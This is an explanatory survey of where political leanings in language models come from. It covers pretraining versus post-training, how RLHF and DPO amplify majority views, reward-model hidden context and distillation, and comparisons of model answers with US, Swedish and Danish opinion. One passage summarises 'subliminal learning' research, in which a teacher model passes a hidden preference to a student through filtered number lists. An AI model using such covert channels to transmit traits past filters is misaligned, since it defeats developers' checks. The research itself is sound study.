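| Bladon and Bent | Forced choices between countries | Post-training |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances in free-text answers | SFT (pretraining not tested) |
| Christian and colleagues | Ranks and probabilities of single words | Pretraining |
| Yahia and colleagues | Probabilities of stereotyped sentences | Pretraining |
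| Itzhak and colleagues | Errors of judgment caused by irrelevant details | Pretraining |

Studies that measure the probability a model assigns to a word or sentence mostly suggest that the leaning comes from pretraining. Lerner and Yvon, for example, measured perplexity and found that tuning barely changed which parties' text a model predicted best. When researchers instead ask a model for a position, post-training has a large effect, which makes sense because post-training is largely practice in answering requests. Itzhak and colleagues' result is a partial exception, because they asked for decisions and still found that the base model mattered more.

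Both sides could be right about the same model. Suppose a corpus has two equally common kinds of writer, one that takes China's side 95% of the time and one that does so 5% of the time. A base model with no clue about which kind to imitate takes China's side 50% of the time, for log-odds of zero. If post-training makes the model imitate the first kind 95% of the time, the figure becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90%, for log-odds of about 2.3. Post-training has then made the model favor one of the two points of view it learned in pretraining, without teaching it anything new about China.

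One of Bladon and Bent's results counts against this explanation for Qwen. They wrote their Chinese scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which should have led a base model to imitate writers who favor China, but Qwen's base model moved toward China by only 0.13. Either it had not learned to connect that style with taking China's side in such incidents, or the test could not elicit the connection.

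### Where the findings conflict

Differences in measurement do not explain every disagreement between the studies. Bladon and Bent's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, is too general even if it is applied only to stances, because Ceron and colleagues found that most base models' positions on domestic policy already matched the stances in their pretraining data. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) also obtained political answers from base models, by putting examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the answer on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

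Pretraining text can also create a leaning on the subject that Bladon and Bent studied. Waight and colleagues continued Llama 2's pretraining on state-coordinated documents, which made the model more favorable to the Chinese government. But they asked about China's leaders and institutions, whereas Bladon and Bent used hypothetical incidents and left out subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, where they expected the Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest.

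Post-training can override a political leaning set in pretraining. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced almost any political leaning from a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, varying the share of answers from each party's majority. Among the resulting models' answers that matched one party or the other, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99%. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, which may hold for stereotyped associations but is too strong as a general claim.

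Those test questions were rewordings of questions in the training data. On questions that the data did not cover, the models still moved toward the more common party, but less far. A leaning from pretraining may therefore persist mainly on subjects that post-training does not cover. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not score the base models.

The order of training also mattered. A second round of SFT with roughly balanced answers brought every version back to an even split. Balanced DPO data largely preserved the models' existing leanings, and versions with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. The DPO result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that a stance set in SFT tends to last.

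### An experiment that would decide it

Bladon and Bent suggest repeating their test on models such as OLMo, whose developers publish a version from each training stage. That would show when a preference becomes measurable, but not whether it depends on the pretraining text, because all the versions share a corpus.

A decisive experiment would extend Itzhak and colleagues' swap to the pretraining corpus. Researchers would pretrain two models identically except for the stance of the political documents in their training data, then give each model two kinds of post-training with opposite stances. Itzhak and colleagues considered varying the corpus but rejected it as too costly. It is feasible for small models, since Yahia and colleagues tested 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. Those models would not be enough by themselves because existing corpora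 tend to have similar political stances, so researchers would have to add or remove political text deliberately.

The invented results below show how to read the outcome. The numbers are log-odds of supporting more immigration.

| | Post-training data in favor | Post-training data against |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data in favor | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Pretraining data against | +1.4 | −1.6 |

Changing the pretraining data moves the result by 0.6 in either column, and changing the post-training data moves it by 3.0 in either row, so post-training has five times the effect in this example. The ratio would depend on how one-sided the researchers made each dataset, so they should use imbalances like those in real training data. In OLMo 3, for example, the political documents in the SFT set are considerably more one-sided than those in the pretraining corpus.

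The researchers would also need to repeat each training run with different random seeds. In Yahia and colleagues' study, changing the seed had very little effect on the overall stereotype score but moved the score for physical appearance by as much as 19 points. The researchers should then test all four models on word probabilities, forced choices and free-text answers. If the pretraining effect were large for word probabilities and small for written answers, the two sides would mostly have been describing different parts of the same process. If it were also large for written answers on topics absent from the post-training data, developers could not rely on post-training alone to correct a leaning, since no set of examples covers every question that users ask.

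## What does the learning algorithm add of its own?

A training method can make a model express views in different proportions from those in its training data. Preference optimization, for example, can turn a narrow majority among raters into near unanimity in the model's answers, even if the raters perfectly represent the population. The data is therefore not the only possible source of a leaning, though researchers on both sides of the dispute over pretraining and post-training look for the source there.

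### How a narrow majority becomes a near certainty

Slocum and colleagues derive this result from the objectives of RLHF and DPO. Suppose a request has two possible answers, one supporting a policy and one opposing it, and a share p of raters prefers the supportive one. RLHF first trains a reward model, which gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂. In the usual design, the predicted share of raters who prefer the first answer is

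e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The reward model fits the ratings best when this prediction equals p, just as the best prediction for the death penalty documents was the share that said "wrong". The scores then differ by the log-odds of the raters' preference:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

RLHF then adjusts the starting model, which has usually gone through SFT already. Let q₀ be the starting model's probability of giving the supportive answer, and q the new probability. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the starting one:

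q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂ − β [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The slope of this expression is zero where

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) + (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p))

The new model's log-odds are therefore the starting model's log-odds plus the raters' log-odds divided by β. Equivalently, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. DPO uses no separate reward model but has the same optimum.

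Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which multiplies the raters' log-odds by 10 to 100. The table shows how often the trained model would give the majority's answer if the starting model gave both answers equal probability.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
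| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

With β at 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split for every kind of answer. If nine in ten raters reject an insulting reply, the model would still give it one time in ten, while a developer wants it to disappear. A small β makes it disappear, but does the same to an opinion that one rater in ten holds.

Favoring the majority can also remove raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If every rater picked the better of two answers 75% of the time, two raters would disagree at about that rate. At β = 0.1, a model trained on their judgments would give the better answer more than 99.99% of the time, much as a majority vote of many raters would. This is an improvement if the question is about arithmetic. But a 75/25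 split over immigration would produce the same preference data, so training would remove the minority view just as it removes mistakes.

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty, which favors models that spread their probability over many answers (high entropy) and discourages answers that the starting model was unlikely to give. Because β controls both effects, a developer who lowers it so that the model learns more from the raters also weakens the pressure for variety.

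Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own setting, α. The probability of an answer is proportional to q₀^(β/α) p^(1/α), where q₀ is now that answer's starting probability. If α is 1, the starting model gives both answers equal probability, and raters split 80/20, the odds in favor of the majority's answer are 4 to 1 instead of a million to 1.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF and paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings. But quality fell as α rose. The best results came from settings between standard training and proportional representation, so in practice the method reduces the majority's advantage but does not remove it.

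### When the raters are evenly split

If p is 0.5, the raters' log-odds are zero and training leaves the starting model's preference unchanged, whatever the value of β. A model that supported a policy 70% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. A balanced panel of raters therefore does not remove the model's existing leaning.

The starting model's leaning can also outweigh a small majority of raters. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that the starting model disfavors by 9 to 1. At β = 0.1, training on their preferences multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7.4, so the trained model still gives it only 45% of the time.

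In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) focus on the bias inherited from the starting model. They show that RLHF reproduces the raters' split between answers exactly only when β is 1 and the starting model gives those answers equal probability. Otherwise a bias remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so collecting better preference data would not fix it.

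They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference has almost no effect on the model's answers. It occurs when the starting model already gives one answer almost every time, whereas the near certainties in the table come from a small β. Without any penalty, a majority of 51 to 49 is enough for the optimal model to give only the majority's answer.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether starting models are this one-sided by having Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta, write two answers to each request. The starting models usually gave one of the two answers nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Length may explain part of this. If each extra piece of text halves an answer's probability, an answer that is ten pieces longer is about a thousand times less likely.

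This is weak evidence about opinions, because a model can express the same stance in many ways. It could be a thousand times more likely to write one paragraph than another and still support and oppose a policy equally often.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is like setting α to 1 and β to 0 in Soft Preference Learning. In theory, this reproduces the raters' proportions. But nothing then keeps the model close to ordinary language, and OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose to more than 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. A revised version keeps the old penalty for text to which the starting model assigns a low probability. It reduced the divergence between the model's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

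These formulas describe the best possible result of training, which a real run may not reach. They assume that the reward model learns the exact proportion of raters who prefer each answer and that the language model is flexible enough to match any set of probabilities. For more than two answers, Slocum and colleagues' formula also requires preferences that fit a single scale, which rules out a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In standard preference data, the two answers to a political question often take the same side, so for many such questions there is no majority for training to amplify.

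### Why one reward model averages groups that disagree

The share p combines the judgments of people who may disagree for good reasons. A reward model usually has no information about the rater, so its single score has to blend their views.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. In its hypothetical example, an assistant advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, although low-income students rely on that information.

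Counting users' preferences can give a different result from weighing them by how much each user gains or loses. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of users vote against it. At β = 0.1, an assistant that was initially equally likely to mention or omit the grant would end up omitting it with odds of about a million to one.

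Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the other answers. In the following invented example, raters rank three answers about a policy.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
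| 40% | Support | Balanced | Oppose |
| 35% | Oppose | Balanced | Support |
| 25% | Balanced | Support | Oppose |

The supportive answer beats the balanced one among 40% of raters and the opposing one among 65%, for an average of 52.5%. The opposing answer averages 35%. The balanced answer averages 62.5%, the highest score, even though the fewest raters rank it first. If raters had seen only the supportive and opposing answers, the supportive one would have won by 65% to 35%. The outcome can therefore depend on which answers the developer includes in the comparison. As with other uses of Borda's rule, raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

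Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when disagreement is random in the same way for every answer, a reward model trained on pooled ratings ranks answers by their average benefit to the raters. When disagreement is concentrated on certain answers, as with the Pell Grant, the ranking can be wrong. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but the researchers warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

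Their alternative has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals hidden disagreement. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on one set alone, the answers' text accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the set. When they trained on both, it accounted for only 53%, so the method had detected a conflict that nobody had labeled. A conflict between political groups may be harder to detect, and a developer who found one would still have to decide how to treat it.

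### Raters' taste for familiar text

A habit that all raters share does not show up as disagreement. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found one such habit in preference datasets, a tendency to favor familiar text. They call it typicality bias and relate it to established findings in cognitive psychology. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), raters favor text to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. If so, even a perfectly estimated reward model would retain the bias.

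This bias can amplify a starting model's leaning even when the raters have no preference between two stances. Suppose the reward model adds a small bonus for familiarity, equal to 0.1 times the natural logarithm of an answer's starting probability. At β = 0.1, the formula then squares the starting odds, so if 70% of the starting model's answers supported a policy, about 84% of the trained model's answers will. The calculation assumes that the more common stance also sounds more familiar, which is plausible, but a rare opinion in ordinary prose may sound more familiar than a common one in an unusual style.

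*BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO also absorbed other biases that raters shared, in every setting and model tested. One dataset contained 30,847 judgments by 227 people, whose shared biases concerned answers' length and formatting. Another had a planted bias about the gender or race suggested by the name signed at the end of an answer. An adjusted version of DPO removed most of the bias, but a developer can correct only the biases that someone has thought to look for.

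Replacing human raters with models might not avoid a preference for familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research in which model judges favored any text they could easily predict, including text they hadn't written. This had looked like a preference for their own writing.

### An experiment with eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues tested amplification by controlling the share of each opinion in the training data. They used OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The three pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they made eleven training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained on half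 the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and left out the other half.

The researchers trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, along five paths. One used SFT alone, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so only the last stage could favor a group.

A model's agreement score is the percentage of its answers that match the first group, out of those that match either group. If 70% of the training answers come from Democrats and the model's agreement score is 85%, the amplification is 15 percentage points. The table gives each path's average amplification on the questions covered in training, across nine combinations of a model and a pair of groups. The averages exclude the balanced and completely one-sided mixtures and can be at most 25 points.

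| Training path | Average amplification (points) | Lowest and highest of nine results |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 and 18.0 |
| SFT alone | 15.4 | 13.2 and 17.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 and 17.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 and 15.2 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 and 8.4 |

Every path amplified the imbalance on average, and only one of the 45 individual results was negative. The paths ending in GRPO amplified it least. Amplification also persisted when the researchers changed the random seed or the prompt, mixed in general training data, or started from models that were already assistants. On questions absent from training, the models almost never amplified the imbalance.

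Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference between DPO and GRPO comes from how the methods learn. DPO always compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. In GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each question and was rewarded for those that matched an answer drawn from the mixture. If all eight choose the same option, their rewards are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing. DPO makes models very confident, so their answers would vary little in a later GRPO stage. The path with the least amplification may therefore owe its result partly to the model learning less from the last training set.

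The GRPO results also show that real training can be far from the theoretical optimum. The training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the optimal model would always give the majority's answer, which is the greatest possible amplification.

The result for SFT is harder to interpret, because the researchers recorded only the model's most likely answer. Suppose SFT taught a model to give the Democrats' answer a probability of 70% on every question, copying a 70/30 mixture exactly. Its most likely answer would be the Democrats' every time, so its agreement score would be 100% and its amplification 30 points.

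Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it, with the largest decrease for SFT. This check is inconclusive because it compares the model with the survey answers of real Democrats and Republicans. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose an answer, a model that gives it a 70% probability exceeds the Democrats' figure and gets the highest possible score. A model that faithfully copied its training mixture would again look amplified.

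Skobelev and colleagues provide a more direct test of SFT. They fine-tuned four assistants on individual answers to three large surveys, then compared how often two of an assistant's answers to the same question matched with how often two people's answers did. Before this training, three of the assistants typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough training data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. This supports the theoretical expectation that SFT, which is next-word prediction on chosen examples, copies the proportions in its data. Much of the amplification that Liu and colleagues measured after SFT may therefore come from taking only the most likely answer, although a user whose program does the same would still see the majority answer amplified.

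DPO does seem to add confidence of its own. Liu and colleagues trained models on balanced data and measured their confidence on a scale from 0 (equal probability for every option) to 1 (certainty). Confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone but about 0.7 when DPO followed. The DPO models agreed with each group on about half of the questions, yet took a firm side on many individual ones.

Small chance imbalances could be one cause. Each question had 25 training examples, an odd number, so they could not split evenly between the groups. At β = 0.1, the value this study used for DPO, the formula turns a 13 to 12 split into odds of about 2.2 to 1 and a 15 to 10 split into odds of 58 to 1.

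Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. For this test, the SFT and DPO data included reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote to support each answer. The agreement scores roughly matched the training mixture, so a model trained on 70% Democratic answers agreed with Democrats about 70% of the time. The models still learned the leaning, and each answer was almost certain once they had written their reasoning.

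### When later training can undo a leaning

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second round of SFT on balanced data removed an existing party leaning, while DPO on balanced data mostly preserved it. The p^(1/β) formula explains this difference. SFT moves a model toward the proportions in its new data, whatever the model did before. DPO multiplies the starting odds by a factor that depends on the preferences in the data. When those preferences are evenly split, the factor is 1, so the odds stay the same.

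Adding a third stage, so that training used both DPO and GRPO after SFT, often made a leaning harder to remove, though the effect depended on the base model. For each base model, the researchers made eleven versions with different party leanings and checked whether any mixture in the last stage could bring each version to an even split. With only DPO or GRPO after SFT, this failed for at most two of the eleven versions of any model. When GRPO came last, after SFT and DPO had both used the original mixture, it failed for four versions of Llama, five of Qwen and eight of OLMo. When DPO came last, after SFT and GRPO, it failed for three versions of Llama, seven of Qwen and none of OLMo.

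GRPO's failures fit the explanation based on variety. If a model always gives the Republican answer, GRPO has no Democratic answers to reward. A training path can therefore have a low amplification score and still be bad at correcting an earlier leaning.

A model's current answers also aren't enough to tell how stable its leaning is. The researchers took models that agreed mostly with Democrats after three stages and fine-tuned them further on Republican answers. Models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage switched on 28% of the answers that had matched the Democrats', while models that had originally leaned Republican switched on 83%. If a developer corrects a model's leaning, a customer's later fine-tuning may therefore restore the original leaning more easily than an ordinary test would suggest.

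### How a leaning passes from one model to another

Distillation can copy a teacher model's opinions when the teacher's answers contain them, as they do in Alpaca. Liu and colleagues tested whether a leaning also passes through answers to ordinary tasks. They had each model in pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions each from WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They then fine-tuned smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers.

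Students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers. This held for every task, training path, pair of groups and type of student, including on opinion questions that the teachers had not seen in training. Some MMLU questions concern the humanities and social sciences, where an answer could reveal a value, but this does not explain the transfer through arithmetic. The transfer was strongest from teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO, and weakest from those trained with SFT and then DPO.

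*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported a more surprising version of this effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the procedure, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, although it never saw the instruction about cats.

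Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, a common method that uses relatively little computing power, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was moderate in size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the share of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the researchers removed the prompt for testing, the share was only about 13%. They found no effect with Llama 3.1.

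These limits make hidden signals in numbers an unreliable way for a political leaning to spread. But they do not rule out the transfer that Liu and colleagues found from a Llama teacher to students from other model families, which occurred through answers to real tasks. That study's main experiments also used LoRA, so the result may not hold when a developer trains all of a model's parameters. Until this is known, removing political text from a teacher's answers is not enough to show that a student has not acquired the teacher's leaning. To check, a developer would have to ask both models the same value-laden questions.

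## Whose opinions do the answers match within a country?

Training can give a model a leaning and amplify it. Researchers compare a model's answers with those of particular groups, such as Republicans, older people or frequent churchgoers, to see whose opinions they resemble. In most tests in the United States, the answers are closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. In a similar test in Sweden, most models were near the middle.

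### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this research. The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. Pew records who gave each answer, so they could calculate how 60 groups of Americans had responded. They used this collection, named OpinionQA, to test nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The models date from 2020 to 2022, several generations before current assistants.

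The researchers compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of a group that chose it. The match score for one question is

1 − d / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options, leaving out refusals, and d is the distance between the two sets of answers. To find d, one numbers the options in order and looks for the cheapest way to turn one set of shares into the other, when moving all the probability by one option costs 1. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

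In one survey question, Pew asks how much the ease of getting guns legally contributes to gun violence. The options are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". Suppose half of a group chooses the first option and half the second, while a model gives the first a probability of 100%. Half the probability has to move one step to match the group, so the distance d is 0.5 and the score is 0.83. If the model instead gave "not at all" a probability of 100%, half would have to move two steps and half three, so d would be 2.5 and the score 0.17.

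By this measure, all 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any model did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's newer models, tuned with human feedback, matched the public less closely than its older base models. Part of the reason is that one of the newer models, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which lowers its score against any group whose members disagree with each other.

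The base models' answers came closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, although a model that guesses at random produces much the same pattern. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models came closest to those of liberals, people with high incomes, the well educated and people without a religion. Random guessing cannot explain this result, because these models usually gave one answer a very high probability. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning with human feedback did not always have this effect.

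All the models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and those who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues link these results to OpenAI's young, college-educated raters. The raters are a plausible cause, but base models that no rater had influenced also matched older people's opinions poorly.

The researchers then tried to use prompts to bring the models' answers closer to those of 22 of the groups, on 500 questions where the groups often disagree. They described the group in an earlier survey answer, in a short biography, or in an instruction to answer as a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever version worked best, which favors prompting. Most models came somewhat closer to the group, but they improved by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched some groups less well than others.

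Later methods predict a group's opinions more accurately. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from a large American election survey. Asking the model directly for the percentage of a group that would choose each option gave more accurate and less overconfident results than asking it to play individual people. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models on survey results. For Llama 3 70B, this reduced the error in matching college graduates' answers from 0.137 to 0.077, and the error for people who had not finished high school from 0.180 to 0.108. Neither method changes what the model writes when a user asks about gun control without mentioning a group.

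### Newer tests in the United States

Törnberg and Schimmel found that survey scores can change with the wording and with who seems to be asking, so researchers have also tested models on tasks closer to everyday use. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots, ranging from essays to "a very bad and chaotic rap". They combined every issue with 1,000 of the requests and tested eight models from late 2024. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled the stance of each text. In a check against human labels, it sometimes confused wholly favorable texts with mostly favorable ones, but it almost never confused support with opposition.

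When the request was neutral, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of these and took a side on the other 111. Nearly everyone would want some of this one-sidedness, since 25 issues concerned crimes or hateful ideologies. But the model also wrote favorably about gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, which divide Americans, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

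Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, using voters' yes-or-no answers on the website iSideWith. They scored each issue by subtracting the share against from the share in favor, which gives a number between −1 and 1. On average, the models' scores differed from Democrats' by about 0.3 and from Republicans' by about 0.8. Between two groups of voters, those gaps would equal differences in support of about 15 and 40 percentage points.

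The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, but they sometimes differed from Democrats too. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models scored from −0.51 to −0.47. On ten issues, the models were further to one side than the voters of either party. These figures depend on which issues appeared in both collections, and visitors who volunteer their opinions to a political website are not a random sample of voters.

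For *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers and collected 180,126 judgments of their slant. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions, according to Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did.

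Readers saw a slant in OpenAI's models four times as large as in Google's. They saw the second-largest slant in models from Elon Musk's xAI, although the company says it aims for unbiased answers. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, readers saw OpenAI's o3 model as leaning left on 27 topics and as neutral on the other three.

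In June 2026, the Washington Post repeated this test on newer models, this time with a reporter judging the answers (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post asked the models questions from the 2025 study and limited each answer to 30 words. The reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had an AI model label the answers. These labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the balance between left and right stayed fairly stable.

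OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Its answers favored abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and introducing single-payer health care. DeepSeek's model gave one-sided left-leaning answers almost as often, although it was rated near-neutral in 2025. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5 and reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

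Even models that their makers promote as alternatives to left-leaning chatbots leaned left in this test. Grok, from Musk's company, gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model did, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room to add context. The word limit probably made some answers more one-sided, but it cannot fully explain the one-sidedness, because Gemini fit two positions into 30 words almost every time.

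Another 2026 test found a clearer split between companies. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The Post and Forum AI disagree about Grok, but they asked different questions, and Forum AI's result covers only the answers it judged biased and leaves out balanced ones.

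### Why the Swedish results look different

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted IssueBench to Swedish politics before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting advice applications, plus ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks in neutral, positive and negative versions, and collected 148,302 texts in Swedish from six models. For the 97 proposals, they compared the stance of the texts from the neutral versions with the positions of the eight parties in parliament.

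Both scales run from −2 for complete opposition to 2 for complete support. The table shows the average distance between each model and five of the parties, ordered from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Center Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
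| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, which is slightly left of center on the economy but has moved to the right on crime and defense. The parties differed little in how close they were to the models, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers' university, Chalmers University of Technology, titled its press release on the result *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

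Unlike the other five models' answers, Grok's were as close to those of the conservative Moderates, who led the government, as to those of the Social Democrats. They supported making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (1.22), while the other models' answers averaged −0.03. They opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), which the other models' answers supported (0.83). In the press release, the researcher Moa Johansson connects these differences with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. To the extent that xAI trained Grok toward that goal, the resulting bias is explicit.

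These distances are weaker evidence of centrism than they appear. A model that was neutral on every statement would score zero, and its distance from any party would be between 1 and 2, because every party position is at least 1 in strength. A model that mildly supports a statement, with a score of 0.5, is 1.5 away from a party that completely agrees with the statement and also 1.5 away from one that mildly disagrees. The method therefore makes parties with firm positions look distant from a cautious model, even when they are on the same side.

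The neutral prompts may also have invited support. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of asking for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already suggests an answer. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. Because some proposals came from the left and others from the right, a model that supported them all would tend to land in the middle. An AI model labeled the stances, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its labels by hand.

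Even so, the contrast with the American results may be partly real. Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state than the United States, so its political center is further to the left on those issues. An essay in favor of publicly funded health care can therefore count as left-leaning in the United States, where it matches the Democrats' position, and as centrist in Sweden, where the main parties broadly share that view.

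Results from neighboring Denmark suggest that the leaning can persist even when models are measured against a different country's political center. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and colleagues report that several widely used models came out centrist or left of center on a Danish candidate test. However, they used a questionnaire, while the Swedish researchers used writing tasks.

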